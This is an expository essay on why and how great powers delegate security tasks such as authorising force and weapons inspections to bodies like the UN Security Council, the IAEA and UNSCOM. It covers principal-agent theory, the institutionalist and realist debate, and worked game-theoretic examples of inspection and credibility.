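# When Great Powers Delegate Security Tasks to Multilateral Bodies

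## What it means for a great power to delegate a security task

After the Gulf War of 1991, the United States relied on international inspectors to establish whether Iraq had given up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. In 1988, it had sent its own officials to inspect Soviet missiles under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. Both jobs were verification, the gathering and judging of evidence on whether a state keeps a commitment, but the United States delegated only the Iraqi one to international organisations. The great powers of the United Nations (UN) system are the five permanent members of its Security Council (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States). They face the same choice between delegating the work and doing it themselves for many security tasks, from approving a war to guarding a ceasefire.

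Tierney (2008), in *Delegation Success and Policy Failure*, traces the choice to delegate inspections in Iraq to a deadlock over the ceasefire. The United States would not accept a permanent ceasefire without some assurance that the weapons were gone. Iraq refused to admit American troops, saying they would violate its sovereignty and could use the inspections to spy. Both sides could accept UN inspectors. In Resolution 687, of 3 April 1991, the Security Council gave the nuclear work to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which already inspected nuclear plants around the world. For chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles, it created a new body, the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM). The inspectors could pick sites that neither Iraq nor any member of the Council had named.

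### Delegation and pooling

*Delegation under anarchy* (Hawkins, Lake and colleagues, 2006) gives the standard definition of delegation, "a conditional grant of authority from a principal to an agent" that lets the agent act on the principal's behalf. In international politics the principals are states and the agent is usually a multilateral body, meaning a standing organisation of three or more states with its own organs or staff. The grant must be limited in time or scope, and an actor counts as a principal only if it can both give the authority and revoke it. For example, the US president becomes an agent of Congress when Congress authorises him to write environmental rules and can later withdraw that permission. Congress's power to remove him by impeachment does not by itself make him its agent. Tierney calls a grant that nobody can revoke an abdication.

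An agent may use its authority in ways its principals dislike, and supervising it takes money and effort even when it does what they want. Hawkins and colleagues call both problems agency losses. States could avoid most of these losses by dictating every step. But Voeten, who analyzes the Security Council in the same principal-agent terms, describes a difficult trade-off in which tight control keeps the body's decisions close to the states' aims but can destroy the neutrality or expertise that made the body worth using.

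Hooghe and Marks (2014), in *Delegation and pooling in international organizations*, distinguish delegation from pooling, which they define as joint decision-making among the principals themselves. A state that delegates risks the agent pursuing its own agenda, whereas a state that pools risks being outvoted. Hooghe and Marks scored 72 international organisations on both dimensions for 2010 and found almost no correlation between the two (0.02). The International Maritime Organization, which sets rules for shipping, takes many decisions by simple majority, but its staff of 300 does little more than secretarial work. In the Andean Community, a South American trade body, the secretariat drafts legislation and can take member states to court, while the members keep a national veto over final decisions. Across the sample, organisations that covered more policy areas had more delegation and less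 pooling. Hooghe and Marks had expected this, since a broad organisation gives its members more to delegate and more votes that would hurt them at home if they lost.

*The Concept of International Delegation* (Bradley and Kelley 2008) defines delegation more broadly, as any grant of authority by two or more states to an international body, including a council made up of the states themselves, whether or not the grant is revocable. This definition has the advantage of covering the Security Council in full. The narrower one is more useful for security tasks, though, because a government that fears a hostile majority needs different protections from one that fears inspectors who stray from their mandate. A veto protects against the majority but does much less to control the inspectors.

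### Alliances and coalitions

Leading an alliance is not delegation either. In *International Security Institutions*, Duffield distinguishes institutions that protect their members from outsiders, such as the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO), from those that protect members from one another, such as arms control treaties and the UN. In an alliance, the smaller members depend on the great power's forces and intelligence, so the great power tends to gain influence. An alliance can still become an agent, or appoint one. In Tierney's example, a NATO commander in Kosovo gets his authority from the North Atlantic Council, the alliance's governing body, and no single member can rewrite his mandate because the Council decides by unanimity. Hooghe and Marks accordingly gave NATO zero for pooling and a modest 0.28 for delegation.

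A coalition that governments assemble for a single operation has no organs to which they could delegate authority. Its members coordinate directly, and each can withdraw. The United States invaded Iraq with such a coalition in 2003, without explicit authorisation from the Security Council. It had also led a coalition in the 1991 Gulf War, with the Council's approval. In 1991 the United States delegated the granting of permission to the Council, while the coalition kept command and did the fighting. Standing groups can be nearly as informal. Abbott and Biersteker (2024) describe how the "G-groups" of leading economies "soft pool" their decisions, meaning that members commit themselves politically but take on no legal obligations and authorise no agent to act for them.

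### The Charter, the veto and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The UN Charter of 1945 forbids states to use force against one another except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation. The Council has five permanent members and ten that the General Assembly elects for two-year terms. Under Chapter VII of the Charter, the Council determines whether a threat to the peace exists and can then impose sanctions or authorise military action. Under Article 25, all UN members agree to carry out the Council's decisions. The General Assembly, in which every member has one vote, can recommend action on peace and security but cannot order it. The Secretary-General heads the permanent staff, which manages peacekeeping missions under the Council's mandates. A Military Staff Committee, drawn from the permanent members' chiefs of staff, exists to advise the Council on the use of armed forces.

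Article 27 of the UN Charter gives the permanent members of the Security Council their veto. A resolution on anything other than procedure needs nine votes and fails if any permanent member votes against it. An abstention does not block a resolution, a practice that the International Court of Justice accepted in 1971. A permanent member that is party to a dispute must abstain when the Council merely recommends a peaceful settlement. It does not have to abstain on enforcement under Chapter VII, so it can veto measures against itself. It can also block any amendment that would remove the veto, because amendments to the Charter take effect only after all five permanent members have ratified them.

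The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, recognises five nuclear-weapon states, the same five countries that hold permanent seats on the Security Council. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept safeguards, the accounting and inspections by which the IAEA checks that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. In return, the nuclear-weapon states promise to share peaceful nuclear technology and to negotiate towards disarmament, but the treaty does not oblige them to accept safeguards. States founded the IAEA in 1957, before the treaty existed. Its inspectors belong to a secretariat under a Director General, and its Board of Governors, made up of member states, can report a violation to the Security Council.

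### Why the Security Council is a hard case

How much authority a state delegates to the Security Council depends on whether it is a member and whether it has a veto. Bradley and Kelley distinguish three positions. A state outside the Council clearly delegates, because the Council can bind it without its vote. An elected member also delegates, because the Council can act over its objection. A permanent member delegates much less, because it can veto any resolution it dislikes, but it still accepts that certain uses of force need the Council's approval to be legal. Its veto also does not help it pass the resolutions it wants. In early 2003, the United States wanted a resolution authorising war on Iraq but could not get the required nine votes without another permanent member vetoing it.

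The veto makes it hard for the Council to appoint an agent, but it also protects the agent once appointed. In Iraq, UN members delegated authority to the Council, which delegated it to the inspectors. Tierney calls the Council a collective principal. The United States was one of its members and could not give the inspectors orders by itself. Changing their instructions required a new Council decision that none of the five permanent members vetoed. UNSCOM set up its own intelligence-analysis unit despite American objections, and in 1995 it created a unit to uncover Iraqi concealment despite Russian objections. Neither government could get the agreement needed to stop UNSCOM.

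Scholars disagree about how free the inspectors were. Hawkins and colleagues use them to distinguish discretion, the leeway that principals write into a mandate, from autonomy, the room for manoeuvre that remains once principals have applied all their controls. They argue that the inspectors had wide discretion over sites and methods but little autonomy, because the United States and other Council members constantly pressed them for particular results. Tierney, who co-wrote that chapter, stressed two years later that the inspectors held to their mandate, whatever the pressure, until the whole Council told them otherwise. His account has better evidence on formal control, since he cites decisions that individual great powers opposed and failed to reverse, but it does not settle how far informal pressure shaped the inspectors' work.

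Resolution 2803, which the Council adopted on 17 November 2025, tests the definition from the other direction. It welcomed a new Board of Peace and authorised the Board to act on the plan for Gaza. *A Veto You Can't See* (JURIST, 2026) objects that the Council lent Chapter VII authority to a body that it did not create, does not staff and cannot review. Donald Trump chairs the Board for an indefinite term. If that description is right, the Council has given authority to a body led by a great power's own president, whereas inspectors answer to fifteen states. The United States could also veto any resolution to take that authority back.

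### Five tasks, from permission to ownership

The table lists security tasks that great powers have delegated, or considered delegating, ordered from least to most by how much authority delegating each one transfers.

| Task | What the body does | What the great power keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Authorising force | The Security Council grants or refuses permission for military action | Its forces, its command and its veto |
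| Supplying troops | The UN directs soldiers whom states have lent to a mission | The choice, mission by mission, whether to send any |
| Inspecting other states | The IAEA or a special commission gathers evidence and reports on it | Its own territory, and its say in how to respond to a violation |
| Inspecting the great powers themselves | International inspectors enter the great power's own sites, as the Chemical Weapons Convention allows | The activities that the treaty leaves out |
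| Owning a technology | An international authority holds the dangerous materials and plants, as planners proposed for atomic energy in 1946 | A share in governing the authority |

The ranking is rough, because the terms of a delegation can matter as much as its subject. Bradley and Kelley measure the extent of a delegation by its legal effect and by the independence of the body, which depends on how precise the mandate is, who oversees the work, who pays and how easily a state can leave. The Council's decisions are binding, but no peacekeepers deploy until governments volunteer soldiers. An inspector's report may bind no one and still do a great power more political damage than a peacekeeping mission would, and governments cannot withdraw a finding already delivered to the Council the way they can withdraw troops. The gap between inspecting other states and inspecting the great powers is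 much clearer, because only the second requires a great power to open its own sites to people it does not command.

### Four schools of explanation

Duffield notes that theorists of every persuasion have expected international institutions to matter least in security. Realists argue that institutions reflect the interests of the strongest states, which will ignore them when compliance becomes inconvenient. Neoliberal institutionalists reply that self-interested states gain from rules and inspections, which reduce uncertainty about what others are doing and make cheating less worthwhile. Principal-agent theorists treat an international body as an actor with its own interests, and ask when the benefits of using it outweigh the expected losses from its pursuing those interests instead of the state's. Constructivists hold that taking part in an institution can change what a state wants. Some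 scholars believe this happened to Chinese officials who worked with the ASEAN Regional Forum, a security dialogue in Asia.

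## What a great power can gain by delegating

Of the four schools, neoliberal institutionalism offers the most detailed account of why a self-interested state would want an international body. *After Hegemony* (Keohane 1984) builds that account from the economics of bargaining, using the example of a paint factory whose soot dirties the washing at a nearby laundry. The laundry could protect itself for $20,000 by moving its drying indoors, while the factory could stop the soot for $10,000. The economist Ronald Coase had argued that the two owners would reach the cheaper solution by themselves, even if the law allowed the factory to pollute. The laundry could pay the factory between $10,000 and $20,000 to stop the soot, and both would gain.

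By the same reasoning, governments with a common interest should be able to reach agreements without any international institution. But Coase's result depends on a legal framework that settles who is liable, perfect information and no transaction costs. Keohane observed that world politics meets none of these conditions. He therefore inverted the theorem, arguing that states will often miss agreements that would benefit all of them, and will value institutions that partly make up for the missing conditions. He called these institutions regimes, meaning the principles, rules and procedures that govern one area of policy, often with an organisation to run them.

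### Bargaining, information and reciprocity

Keohane expected regimes to help governments mainly by making bargaining easier. He expected little from them as law, because sovereign states can always overturn them. Once governments have agreed on principles and a place to meet, each further problem takes less effort to settle than the one before. Putting several issues under one regime also helps them trade a concession on one for a concession on another. His main example was the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the postwar trade regime. A great power that takes a crisis to the Security Council likewise finds the membership, the voting rule and the legal powers already settled.

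Keohane thought that the supply of information mattered most. He compared governments to people buying used cars. A buyer who cannot tell a sound car from a defective one will offer less than a sound car is worth, so owners of sound cars keep them and both sides lose a good trade. Similarly, a government that cannot tell whether a rival will keep its promises discounts them, which hurts honest rivals as well as dishonest ones. Keohane cited Thomas Schelling, who asked in 1960 how the United States could prove to the Soviet Union that it was not planning a surprise attack. Telling the truth would not be enough, because the Americans would need some way to authenticate where their forces were. A state can therefore gain from letting others monitor it, while a secretive government loses agreements that others would otherwise make with it. An international secretariat can help by giving all members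 the same unbiased information.

Information also makes reciprocity workable. In the prisoner's dilemma, the standard model of the problem, each of two players does better by cheating whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if both had cooperated. Players who meet only once will cheat. If they expect to meet again, each can make its cooperation depend on the other's, and the loss of future cooperation may outweigh the gain from cheating now. Keohane acknowledged that governments retaliate poorly in practice. Punishing a violator also hurts the punisher, and by the time he wrote, governments had used GATT's provisions for retaliation only once, without effect. He put more weight on reputation, because the harm falls on the state that breaks its word. But he noted that reputation restrains only violations that others can see. Tariffs are public, but governments can hide weapons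 programmes, so security agreements depend much more on someone detecting violations.

### Why states add an organisation to the rules

Keohane's argument explains why states want rules and information, but two governments could write rules and exchange data on their own. In *Why States Act through Formal International Organizations*, Abbott and Snidal (1998) identify centralisation and independence as two properties that a formal organisation adds. Centralisation means that a single standing body does work the members would otherwise do separately. Independence means that the body can act with some freedom from any one member. Abbott and Snidal's examples include the inspections in Iraq.

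Centralising inspections mostly saves effort and gives every government the same evidence. Independence is harder for a great power to provide on its own. American officials might have been as competent as the inspectors Iraq agreed to admit, but other governments would have had reason to doubt a report from a party to the conflict. The great power gains credibility by giving up control, which exposes it to agency loss.

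A great power will not always want to make that trade. Vabulas and Snidal (2014) argue in *Informal Intergovernmental Organizations (IIGOs)* that states choose informal bodies over formal ones when they need more flexibility, speed or ambiguity, or weaker enforcement. A government that wants to keep its options open in a crisis has all of these needs, while one trying to convince a rival that it has stopped building a weapon needs nearly the opposite.

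Inspections matter most in what Wallander and Keohane (1999) called inclusive institutions, which protect members from one another. Their members are often each other's most likely enemies, so they benefit most from inspections but are also most at risk if the inspectors are biased. Duffield adds that uncertainty about a rival varies from case to case, and that states can reduce it with spy satellites as well as through institutions. Whether they need a multilateral body therefore depends on how much they can learn on their own.

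### Self-binding by the leading state

Ikenberry argues in *After Victory* (2001) that the leading state after a major war has a particular reason to build institutions. It has more power than it can expect to keep, and weaker states, fearing that it will dominate or abandon them, may resist it or turn elsewhere. If it accepts rules that limit how it uses its power, they have less to fear and more reason to cooperate. The leading state gives up some freedom while it is strongest in return for an order that may outlast its strength. Keohane's work supports the idea that such an order can last, since he found that regimes are easier to maintain than to create and that the postwar monetary and trade organisations survived the decline of American dominance.

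The United States after 1945 is the obvious case. In a 1995 reply to realist critics, Ruggie pointed out that American policymakers pursued institutional aims in their approach to the UN, NATO and European unification, despite opposition from realists at home. But realists also expect a dominant state to build institutions, as instruments of its power. The two accounts differ about whether the state will keep following the rules when they become inconvenient, and the record on that is mixed. Keohane noted that the United States followed the Bretton Woods monetary rules for some years when they restricted its freedom of action, then broke them unilaterally in August 1971. The United States bound itself only loosely in the Security Council from the start, because it kept a veto.

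### How much detection an agreement needs

The value of an inspectorate can be worked out in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, here with invented numbers. Two states agree to limit a weapon. As long as both keep the agreement, each earns R = 3 per round. A state that cheats earns T = 5 per round until the other catches it, which happens with probability q in each round. The agreement then collapses, and both earn P = 1 per round from then on. Each state values a payoff in the next round at δ = 0.6 of the same payoff now.

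A state that never cheats expects R + δR + δ²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − δ), or 7.5. Let V stand for what a cheat expects. It earns T now. In the next round there is a probability q that punishment has begun, which is worth P/(1 − δ), and a probability 1 − q that the cheat has escaped and expects V again:

V = T + δ[qP/(1 − δ) + (1 − q)V]

Keeping the agreement pays at least as well as cheating when R/(1 − δ) ≥ V. Solving for V and rearranging gives:

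q ≥ (1 − δ)(T − R) / (δ(R − P))

The right-hand side is the detection threshold, the lowest chance of catching a cheat at which a state does better by keeping an agreement than by breaking it. The threshold rises with the extra gain from cheating, T − R, and falls with the loss from punishment, R − P, and with the weight states give to the future. With the numbers above, it is 0.8/1.2, or 0.67.

Suppose each state relies on national technical means (its own satellites, sensors and other remote methods of checking on others), and these catch a cheat with probability 0.5. Cheating is then worth about 8.2, compared with 7.5 for honesty, so the agreement fails. An international inspectorate that raises the probability to 0.8 cuts the value of cheating to about 7.0, so the agreement holds. If national technical means already caught cheats with probability 0.7, the agreement would hold without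 inspectors.

Changing one or two assumptions can reverse the result.

| Change to the example | Detection threshold | Would an inspectorate at 0.8 help? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | Yes, it saves the agreement |
| Harsher punishment (P = 0) | 0.44 | No, national means at 0.5 are enough |
| False alarms end an honestly kept agreement in one round out of ten | 0.87 | No, it detects too little |
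| Cheating pays more (T = 8) | 1.67 | No, and neither would perfect detection |
| Cheating pays more (T = 8), but states value the future more (δ = 0.8) | 0.63 | Yes, it saves the agreement |

With T = 8 and the original δ, the agreement would require a detection probability above 1, so no improvement in detection can make it hold. The row on false alarms makes Keohane's emphasis on unbiased information somewhat more precise. A state that expects false accusations has less to lose by cheating, because it may be punished even if it complies. An inspectorate that both sides trust to clear the innocent can therefore be worth more than a rival's inspectorate that is slightly better at detecting cheating.

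The inspectorate must also place only a small burden on each state. Suppose it reduces each state's payoff by c points per round while the agreement lasts, counting its budget, the secrets it exposes and any agency loss. At q = 0.8, the agreement survives only if c is no more than a third of a point, even though cooperation beats punishment by 2 points per round. Anything that lowers the payoff from cooperating narrows the gap between keeping the agreement and losing it, so the threat of punishment deters less.

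### The realist objection

Mearsheimer (1994), in *The False Promise of International Institutions*, denies that this reasoning applies to military affairs. He accepts that institutions can discourage cheating by making detection and retaliation more likely. But while a state that loses money to a trade violation can retaliate in the next round, one whose rival has secretly built a decisive weapon may never get the chance. He quotes the political scientist Charles Lipson on the "special peril of defection" in military matters. In the illustration, this peril corresponds to a high T and to doubt about whether the punishment P will ever come.

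Mearsheimer's own summary of the institutionalist case partly answers this objection. Monitoring gives the victim early warning, he writes, so it can protect itself before the cheating does serious harm. Inspectors who find a secret programme while it is still small reduce what the cheat can gain, as well as raising the chance of catching it. In the example, they would have to reduce T from 8 to 5.4 for the agreement to hold at q = 0.8. Whether they could depends on how quickly a violation becomes dangerous. A slow build-up of missiles leaves time to respond, but a weapon that can be assembled in weeks may not.

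Mearsheimer's other objection, which he takes from Joseph Grieco, concerns relative gains. The prisoner's dilemma assumes that each state cares only about its own payoff. Grieco argued that states also compare their payoffs with their rivals', because a richer or better-armed rival could use its lead to coerce them later. Suppose a successful cheat earns 5 while its victim earns nothing, and each state counts every point of lead as worth an extra 0.6 points. Mutual honesty and mutual punishment produce no lead, so their payoffs, R and P, stay the same. But the payoff for cheating, T, rises from 5 to 8, and the agreement becomes impossible. Even a weight of 0.1 would raise the threshold to 0.83, slightly more than the inspectorate can achieve.

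Concern about relative gains can also prevent an agreement that nobody would break. If honest cooperation gave one state 3 points and its rival 7, the first state would subtract 2.4 for its rival's 4-point lead, leaving 0.6. That is less than the 1 point it would get without an agreement. Better inspection would not help, because the state objects to the terms. This is why Mearsheimer insists that solving the problem of cheating would not solve the problem of relative gains.

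Mearsheimer's evidence comes mainly from economic dealings among American allies. Stephen Krasner found that governments negotiating over international communications worried little about cheating and a great deal about who gained more. Michael Mastanduno found the same concern in American policy towards Japan on a fighter aircraft, satellites and high-definition television. Mearsheimer treats these as hard cases for realism because the United States had little to fear militarily from its allies. They are good evidence that governments compare gains, but they do not test whether inspections can make an arms agreement between enemies hold.

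Duffield reports a related argument by Downs, Rocke and Barsoom that applies more directly to arms control. They argue that as an agreement demands more, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of complying. On this view, American and Soviet treaties lasted because they rarely required either side to change its military plans much. Compliance with the more ambitious Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s was poor. If this is right, a record of well-kept treaties is weak evidence of what an inspectorate could achieve, because states chose agreements they had little reason to break.

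### Keohane and Martin's reply

Keohane and Martin (1995), in *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory*, reply that information should be most valuable in security. Realists say that a state must assume the worst about its rivals because it cannot know their intentions. Preparing for the worst is expensive, and a state with better information could pursue policies that serve it better on average. Keohane and Martin point out that realists have always valued intelligence, so they have no reason to dismiss the same information when an institution provides it. The reply is persuasive up to a point, but it assumes that a state will trust the institution's information enough to disarm because of it.

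They argue that concern about relative gains varies with circumstances. They cite Duncan Snidal's finding that it should have little effect on cooperation when the absolute gains are large or when more than two states are involved. It should also weaken when military technology favours the defence. Duffield gives the example of nuclear powers, to whom a rival's numerical lead matters little if their own forces could survive an attack and retaliate. In the illustration, these conditions lower the weight a state puts on its rival's lead, which brings T back down.

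Mearsheimer had already rejected this line of argument. He thought the favourable conditions were rare and noted that the superpowers competed intensely throughout the Cold War, even though their arsenals made conquest nearly impossible. Yet he acknowledged that they signed arms control agreements that roughly reflected the balance of power and satisfied their concerns about cheating. Intense rivalry therefore did not rule out verified agreements, though the Cold War record does not show whether an international body would have improved them.

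Keohane and Martin also argue that institutions can ease disputes over who gains. Several agreements may be possible, each better for some states than for others, and an institution can make one the obvious choice. It can also disclose information, such as the military spending of alliance members, that reassures states that the gains even out over time. Such information would help governments that misjudge how the gains are divided, but not the state in the lopsided example, which knows exactly how much more its rival would gain.

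Their broadest challenge is to ask why governments would invest money and reputation in institutions that make no difference. Mearsheimer predicted in 1990 that NATO might disintegrate once the Soviet threat disappeared, but five years later it was preparing to admit new members. The failed prediction counts against his account of that alliance. But investment alone cannot show what governments want from an institution, since a great power might invest in one to influence weaker states.

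The two sides also disagreed about the Falklands War of 1982, when Britain persuaded its partners in the European Community to maintain sanctions against Argentina after the fighting started. Martin credited the Community, which allowed Britain to offer concessions on the Community budget in exchange. Mearsheimer answered that the deal was easy because fear of cheating had not stood in the way, and that the governments could have made it without the Community. Keohane and Martin replied that some members did fear that others would profit from trade with Argentina. They added that Britain received significant support outside the Community only from Commonwealth countries and the United States, and from the United States only after war had broken out. This comparison makes it plausible that the Community helped, but the case involved friendly states bargaining over policy toward a third party.

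Both sides accept that institutions cannot help two states whose interests conflict completely, and that states create institutions only when they expect to benefit. They disagree about how often great powers have enough in common for an institution to change the outcome. Keohane and Martin concede that evidence is hard to obtain because institutions almost never change while everything else stays the same. Snidal concedes that relative gains matter more between two powers than among many, so the institutionalist case is weakest in a rivalry between two great powers. To settle the question for inspections, researchers would need cases in which rivals kept an agreement they would have broken without inspectors. The survival of an agreement is not enough to show this, because national technical means might have been sufficient to sustain it.

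## What a great power risks by delegating, and how it keeps control

In the worked example, an inspectorate that lowered each state's payoff by more than a third of a point per round undid the agreement it was meant to protect. Part of that loss comes from the agent's own behaviour. Hawkins and colleagues use "slack" to mean independent action unwanted by the principal, and divide it into shirking and slippage. An agent shirks when it puts little effort into the job, as an inspector would by skipping a difficult site. Slippage occurs when the agent shifts policy from what the principal wants towards its own preferences.

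Cortell and Peterson's *Synthesizing Rationalist and Constructivist Approaches to International Organizations* describes two cases of slippage. Before the SARS epidemic, the World Health Organization (WHO) did not issue travel warnings, and it had no authority to enter a country to check how the government was controlling disease. Its medical staff initiated the changes to both practices. At the World Trade Organization, judges gave non-state groups a standing in disputes that they had previously lacked. Neither body could have made these changes without the open or tacit support of some member states. A great power can therefore lose control of an agent that has the support of other members.

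### The controls and what they cost

The most basic control is a narrow mandate, which limits the subjects the agent handles, the tools it has and the steps it must take before using them. Cortell and Peterson think it matters most whether staff need the members' approval each time they act. An agent that always needs approval can do little that its principals dislike, but it also responds poorly to anything they did not foresee. Brown (2009) points out in *Measuring Delegation* that IAEA inspectors, whose routine visits covered only agreed points, missed a covert nuclear programme in Iraq until 1991.

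Vetoes and weighted votes protect a great power from the other principals. At the World Bank, where votes roughly follow financial contributions, the United States held 15.88 per cent of the votes in March 2021. At the International Monetary Fund (IMF), a similar share is enough to block decisions that need an 85 per cent majority, such as admitting a member. Reserved seats offer similar protection, and Hooghe and Marks cite the Security Council's permanent members and the IAEA's Board, which keeps places for ten leading nuclear states. But members who can block one another may deadlock and fail to act on a violation. They may also be unable to correct an agent they have already appointed, as the Security Council found in Iraq.

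A great power that pays much of a body's budget can threaten to pay less. The threat is strongest when contributions are voluntary, as they were for UNSCOM from 1991 to 1996. Brown scores bodies on the source of their money, giving one point if contributions are voluntary, two if members are asked for non-binding shares, and three if members are legally required to pay. Voluntary funding makes an inspectorate easy to stop. It also makes long-term planning difficult and lets an inspected state dismiss the findings as the work of whoever paid for them.

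Governments nearly always approve the head of an organisation, and many also lend it staff. Officials on loan may put their own government first if it will decide their next job. UNSCOM had a small professional staff of its own but borrowed all its inspectors. Control through lent staff does not always make the agent less capable. Brown cites Alexander Thompson's observation that UNSCOM may have had access to more expertise this way than UNMOVIC, the later UN inspectorate for Iraq, which relied less on borrowed staff. But this control also made UNSCOM appear less impartial.

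The staff of a multilateral body usually know more about their work than the governments supervising them, and reporting requirements narrow that gap. Large states can also employ their own experts to follow the staff's work. Hylke Dijkstra, in his work on UN peacekeeping, calls these national staffs "shadow bureaucracies". But inspectors who must tell member states everything cannot promise to protect an inspected state's secrets. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, may therefore leave some of what its inspectors learn out of its reports to members.

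Principals can have agents with opposing interests check one another, or give the work to someone else. The United States took work away from the IMF after the Second World War by offering Europe $17 billion over four years through the Marshall Plan, more than twice the Fund's reserves, and blocking IMF loans to participating countries. Competition gives an agent a reason to please its principal, but if two inspectorates disagree, each government can believe the report it prefers.

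A great power's last resort is to leave the body. Brown scores each treaty's level of obligation by starting at four points and deducting one for each kind of clause that lets a state suspend its duties, withdraw, opt out or attach reservations, reasoning that such clauses make promises less credible. A great power that can leave easily has strong leverage over staff who depend on its money, but the states it wants inspected can usually leave under the same clause.

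### Why others doubt an agent on a short lead

Voeten's trade-off between control and neutrality can be put in numbers, again invented. Suppose outsiders think there is a probability p = 0.2 that a state is hiding a weapons programme. Inspectors report a violation in a share h = 0.8 of the cases where one exists and, by mistake, in a share f = 0.1 of the cases where none does. Outsiders also suspect, with probability s, that a hostile great power dictates a guilty finding whatever the evidence. After a guilty finding, the probability that the state is really cheating is:

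p[s + (1 − s)h] / (p[s + (1 − s)h] + (1 − p)[s + (1 − s)f])

If nobody suspects interference, the finding raises the probability from 20 to 67 per cent. If the suspected chance of interference is 10 per cent, the probability rises only to 52 per cent, and if it is 50 per cent, only to 29 per cent. If everyone is certain that the great power dictates the result, the finding has no effect.

Control does not reduce the credibility of a finding that the great power did not want. If the inspectors clear the state, the probability that it is cheating falls to about 5 per cent whether s is 0 or 0.5, because the great power would never have dictated that result. Control therefore reduces credibility most for the findings that the great power most wants others to believe.

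Some controls create more suspicion than others. A narrow mandate or an end date limits what the inspectors can do without letting any government influence a particular finding. Supplying their staff, or deciding each year whether to pay them, brings a government much closer to influencing what they find. A great power that wants both safety and credibility should therefore rely on limits set in advance. But those limits still apply when something unexpected happens and it wants the inspectors to do more.

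### How often states delegate, and how much

States accept these risks fairly often. In *When, What, and Why do States Choose to Delegate?*, Koremenos (2008) examined agreements in the United Nations Treaty Series and found that almost half involve some kind of delegation. States most often delegated dispute settlement, frequently to an existing court or arbitration tribunal. They delegated to outside bodies more when an agreement was hard to enforce, when they faced more uncertainty, and when the parties were more numerous or more diverse. A tribunal usually acts only when a party brings it a case, so these figures are weak evidence of how willing states are to delegate inspections or the command of troops.

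The finding on diversity seems to contradict the theory. Hawkins and colleagues expect states to delegate less when their preferences differ more, or when the voting rules do not match the distribution of power. A formal model in *International Cooperation, Information Transmission, and Delegation* likewise implies that states delegate only if their aims are close enough and they know each other's preferences fairly well. The finding and the theory could both be right, because a treaty collection contains only agreements that states managed to reach and so leaves out rivals too far apart to agree. Among states that do reach an agreement, the more diverse may have more need of a referee, but rival great powers may be unable to reach one.

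Hooghe and Marks measured how far the largest member of each of their 72 organisations exceeded the average member in material capabilities, including military spending, population and energy use. Organisations with a more dominant member delegated less, and the effect was statistically significant (standardised coefficient −0.12, standard error 0.04). Having a more dominant member had no clear effect on pooling. Delegation may be lower because a dominant state has the most freedom of action to lose, or because smaller members resist delegation when they expect the dominant state to capture the agent. The data cannot separate the two explanations.

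The model also accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in delegation, compared with two-thirds for pooling. The delegation score covers only the formal powers of secretariats, such as proposing policy, drafting the budget and starting the suspension of a member. It doesn't count inspections, so it leaves out most of the IAEA's power. *Measuring International Authority* (Hooghe, Marks and colleagues, 2017) has a larger dataset that follows 76 organisations year by year from 1950 to 2010, so researchers can see when members loosened or tightened their control.

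Brown's measure suits security bodies better because it gives more weight to monitoring than to any other service. It adds up points for what an agent does, how freely it acts and what resources it has.

| Part of the score | What earns points | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Services | Shaping rules (4), monitoring (7), judging compliance (3), enforcement (5) | 19 |
| Autonomy | Choosing staff (3), raising money (6), freedom from members' management (2), members' obligations (7) | 18 |
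| Resources | Budget relative to world output (5), number of staff (3) | 8 for the IAEA and IMF, possibly more for others |

The IAEA's score for influence over the rules rose from 0 in 1957 to 1 in 1970 and 3 by 1998. Its monitoring score rose from 1 in the 1960s to 3 in 1970, when the NPT gave it the power to choose when to inspect and to start special inspections.

The score also reflects an attempt by member states to regain control. In 1972, they expanded the IAEA's Board from 23 seats to 34, explicitly to give the states that would bear the burden of the new safeguards more control over the staff. Brown measures freedom from members' management mainly by the smallest share of members that can force a change. On this measure, the IAEA fell from 0.843 to 0.777. Comparison with its 1958 score of 0.818 is less reliable because that figure matches a simple majority of the Board, while the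 later ones match a two-thirds majority. The score falls in 1972 under either rule.

Some of the scoring depends heavily on judgement. Brown chose the weights himself because there was no data to derive them from, and he accepts that some of his measures are debatable. He gives the OPCW all five points for enforcement because it can recommend collective action, deny members benefits and decree a trade embargo, but elsewhere in the paper he says it has no enforcement authority. The measure is better for tracking one body over time than for ranking different bodies. Brown used it to test whether powerful states create international bodies for their own ends or to meet shared needs, and found the reasons for delegation too complex for a simple answer.

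### Control outside the rules

All these measures rest mainly on written powers, which a great power can sometimes get around. In *Controlling Institutions* (2011), Randall Stone argues that the other members let the leading state intervene informally when its most important interests are at stake, and in return get more say under the formal rules than their power would otherwise win them. He developed the argument for economic organisations, particularly the IMF.

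Malis, Rosendorff and Smith (2021), in *A Political Economy of International Organizations*, show how such influence could work without any instruction from the leading state. In their model, which follows the World Bank's procedures, a secretariat proposes projects and member states vote on them. Each project has some public value, which the other members care about, and some private political value to the leading state. The secretariat wants as many projects as possible to pass and dislikes losing votes, so it sometimes recommends a project of modest public value because the leading state will back it. The other members accept this as long as they gain more from the leading state's money and the staff's expertise than they lose from the bad projects.

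In the model, staff expertise threatens the leading state. The better the staff can tell good projects from bad, the more closely the other members follow their advice, and the less the leading state can achieve with its votes. If the staff become too good at judging projects, the leading state gets so few of its own projects that it prefers to leave. A great power could likewise leave an inspectorate whose evidence was so strong that no government could influence its findings, although it might still value such evidence against an enemy.

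The evidence on informal influence comes mostly from finance. Malis and colleagues cite studies, including Stone's, that found countries important to the United States received IMF loans with fewer and looser conditions. This influence sometimes reaches security matters. In 1992, after voting against an American-sponsored resolution on Iraq, Zimbabwe reversed its position on the Security Council when it was threatened with new IMF loan conditions.

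A great power can also avoid agency loss by not creating an agent. It can instead work through an informal intergovernmental organisation, which Vabulas and Snidal define as a group of states that meets regularly and shares an expectation about its purpose, but has no binding agreement or independent secretariat. Roger's *Preferences, Power and the Emergence of Informal Intergovernmental Organizations* (2016) counts 31 of these bodies in 1975 and 179 in 2005, when they made up about a third of all intergovernmental organisations.

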